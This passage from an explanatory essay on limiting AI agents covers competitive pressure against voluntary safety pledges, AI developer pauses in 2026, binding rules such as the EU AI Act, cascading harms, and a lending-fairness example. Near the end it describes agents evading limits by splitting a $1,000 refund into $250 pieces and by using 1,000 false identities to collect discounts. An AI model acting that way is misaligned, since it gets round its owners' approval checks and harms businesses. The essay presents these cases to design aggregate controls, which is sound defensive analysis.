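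### One rule for all competitors

Safety checks take time and computing power, so Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents may lose business to riskier ones, the same pressure that broker-dealers faced over naked access. They suggest safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more. This is more likely to work when the harm falls on customers, who would pay to avoid it, than when it falls on strangers.

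Reid and colleagues think voluntary restraint fails when agents share a limited resource, because companies whose agents take more soon overtake those whose agents hold back. They cite simulations of shared fisheries and pastures in which LLMs given neutral instructions used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy. The simulations show that such agents don't restrain themselves by default, but not what companies would do if they could see the resource running out.

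In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A safety limit that depends on a lead over competitors is likely to fail when competition is closest.

Developers did pause later in the year. According to ABI Research, OpenAI announced on 7 August, after the Hugging Face incident, that it would delay its Astra model. It began releasing the model on 3 September. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported that in late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved the planned release of Astra's successor.

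These pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without a law requiring it, even at considerable cost. But most came after an incident had already done harm. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when to restart, and its competitors were free to carry on.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In the game between two broker-dealers, each would have gained $2 million by breaking a promise to check orders. The accord is the same kind of promise, although public attention and the auditors may discourage the companies from breaking it.

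Illinois and the EU have passed binding laws. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk and requires risk management and human oversight, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe. If regulators enforce these requirements, a bank that meets them does not lose customers to a less careful bank in the EU. But governments can weaken binding limits too. In July the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The 2026 record is therefore better evidence that voluntary limits are weak than that binding ones succeed.

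### Harm within limits, split actions and loose limits

Agents can cause serious harm even when each stays within a binding limit. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) argues that the main danger is a cascade in which millions of agents each do what they should but together cause something like a flash crash, possibly well beyond the financial system. A single agent that books the wrong flight is less of a danger, it argues, because its owner will learn to trust it less.

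Some of this harm is less dramatic and can already be measured. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no way to communicate. Checks on individual prices miss this kind of harm, as they do in trading.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give another example, from lending, as a short proof. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has short credit histories, so its credit scores are less certain. A lender's agents subtract 40 points from each score in that group and 10 from each score in the other, then approve anyone who still has at least 670. If the original scores in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 700 and a standard deviation of 50, the agents approve about 42%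 of the group with short histories and 66% of the other. Each agent still passes its own fairness check every time, because it treats applicants with the same adjusted score identically.

One possible answer is to limit the overall result. The lender could set a maximum gap of ten percentage points between the groups' approval rates and send applications to people when the gap is larger. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues expect this kind of monitoring to make such violations rarer and shorter, but also to cause false alarms, delays and lost business. They present this as a hypothesis to test. Such monitoring works only for harms that someone thought to measure. The lender catches this gap because it compares applicants with long and short histories. It could miss a gap between groups it never compared, and a cascade that nobody predicted would be even harder to catch.

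An agent can also stay under a limit by splitting its actions. If refunds above $250 need approval, an agent trying to satisfy an angry customer could send $1,000 as four refunds of $250. A company can address this by adding up refunds by customer and order, as Deloitte recommends that trading firms do with split orders. The total must also cover all of the company's agents, because ten agents with separate $5,000 caps can lose $50,000.

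An agent's total activity is much harder to measure when the agent poses as many. A shop might offer each new customer a $20 discount, and an agent with 1,000 false identities could collect $20,000 without any single account exceeding the limit. If identities were tied to legal owners, the shop could count all 1,000 accounts as one customer. On the open internet, where nobody can require such identities, the shop has to ask for other proof that each customer is new or stop making the offer.

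Finally, companies that sell agents could loosen the limits to win business. A customer whose agent stops at $5,000 may prefer a supplier that sets the cap at $50,000. A law requiring a cap might not solve this, because broker-dealers' thresholds still vary in quality more than a decade after the Market Access Rule. Regulators could ask companies to justify a cap by comparing it with normal activity, as SEC staff did in 2014.

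Insurance might create the opposite incentive. Tomašev and colleagues propose premiums that depend on an agent's risk. If the refund fault has a 2% chance of happening in a year, the expected loss is $1,200 with no cap and $100 with a cap of $5,000. An insurer could charge up to $1,100 a year less for the capped agent, which would give the customer a reason to prefer the tighter limit. But insurers would need data on how often agents fail, and few companies have used agents long enough to supply it. The discount would also reflect only losses that the customer has to pay for, so it would account for harm to others only if the law made companies liable for what their agents do.
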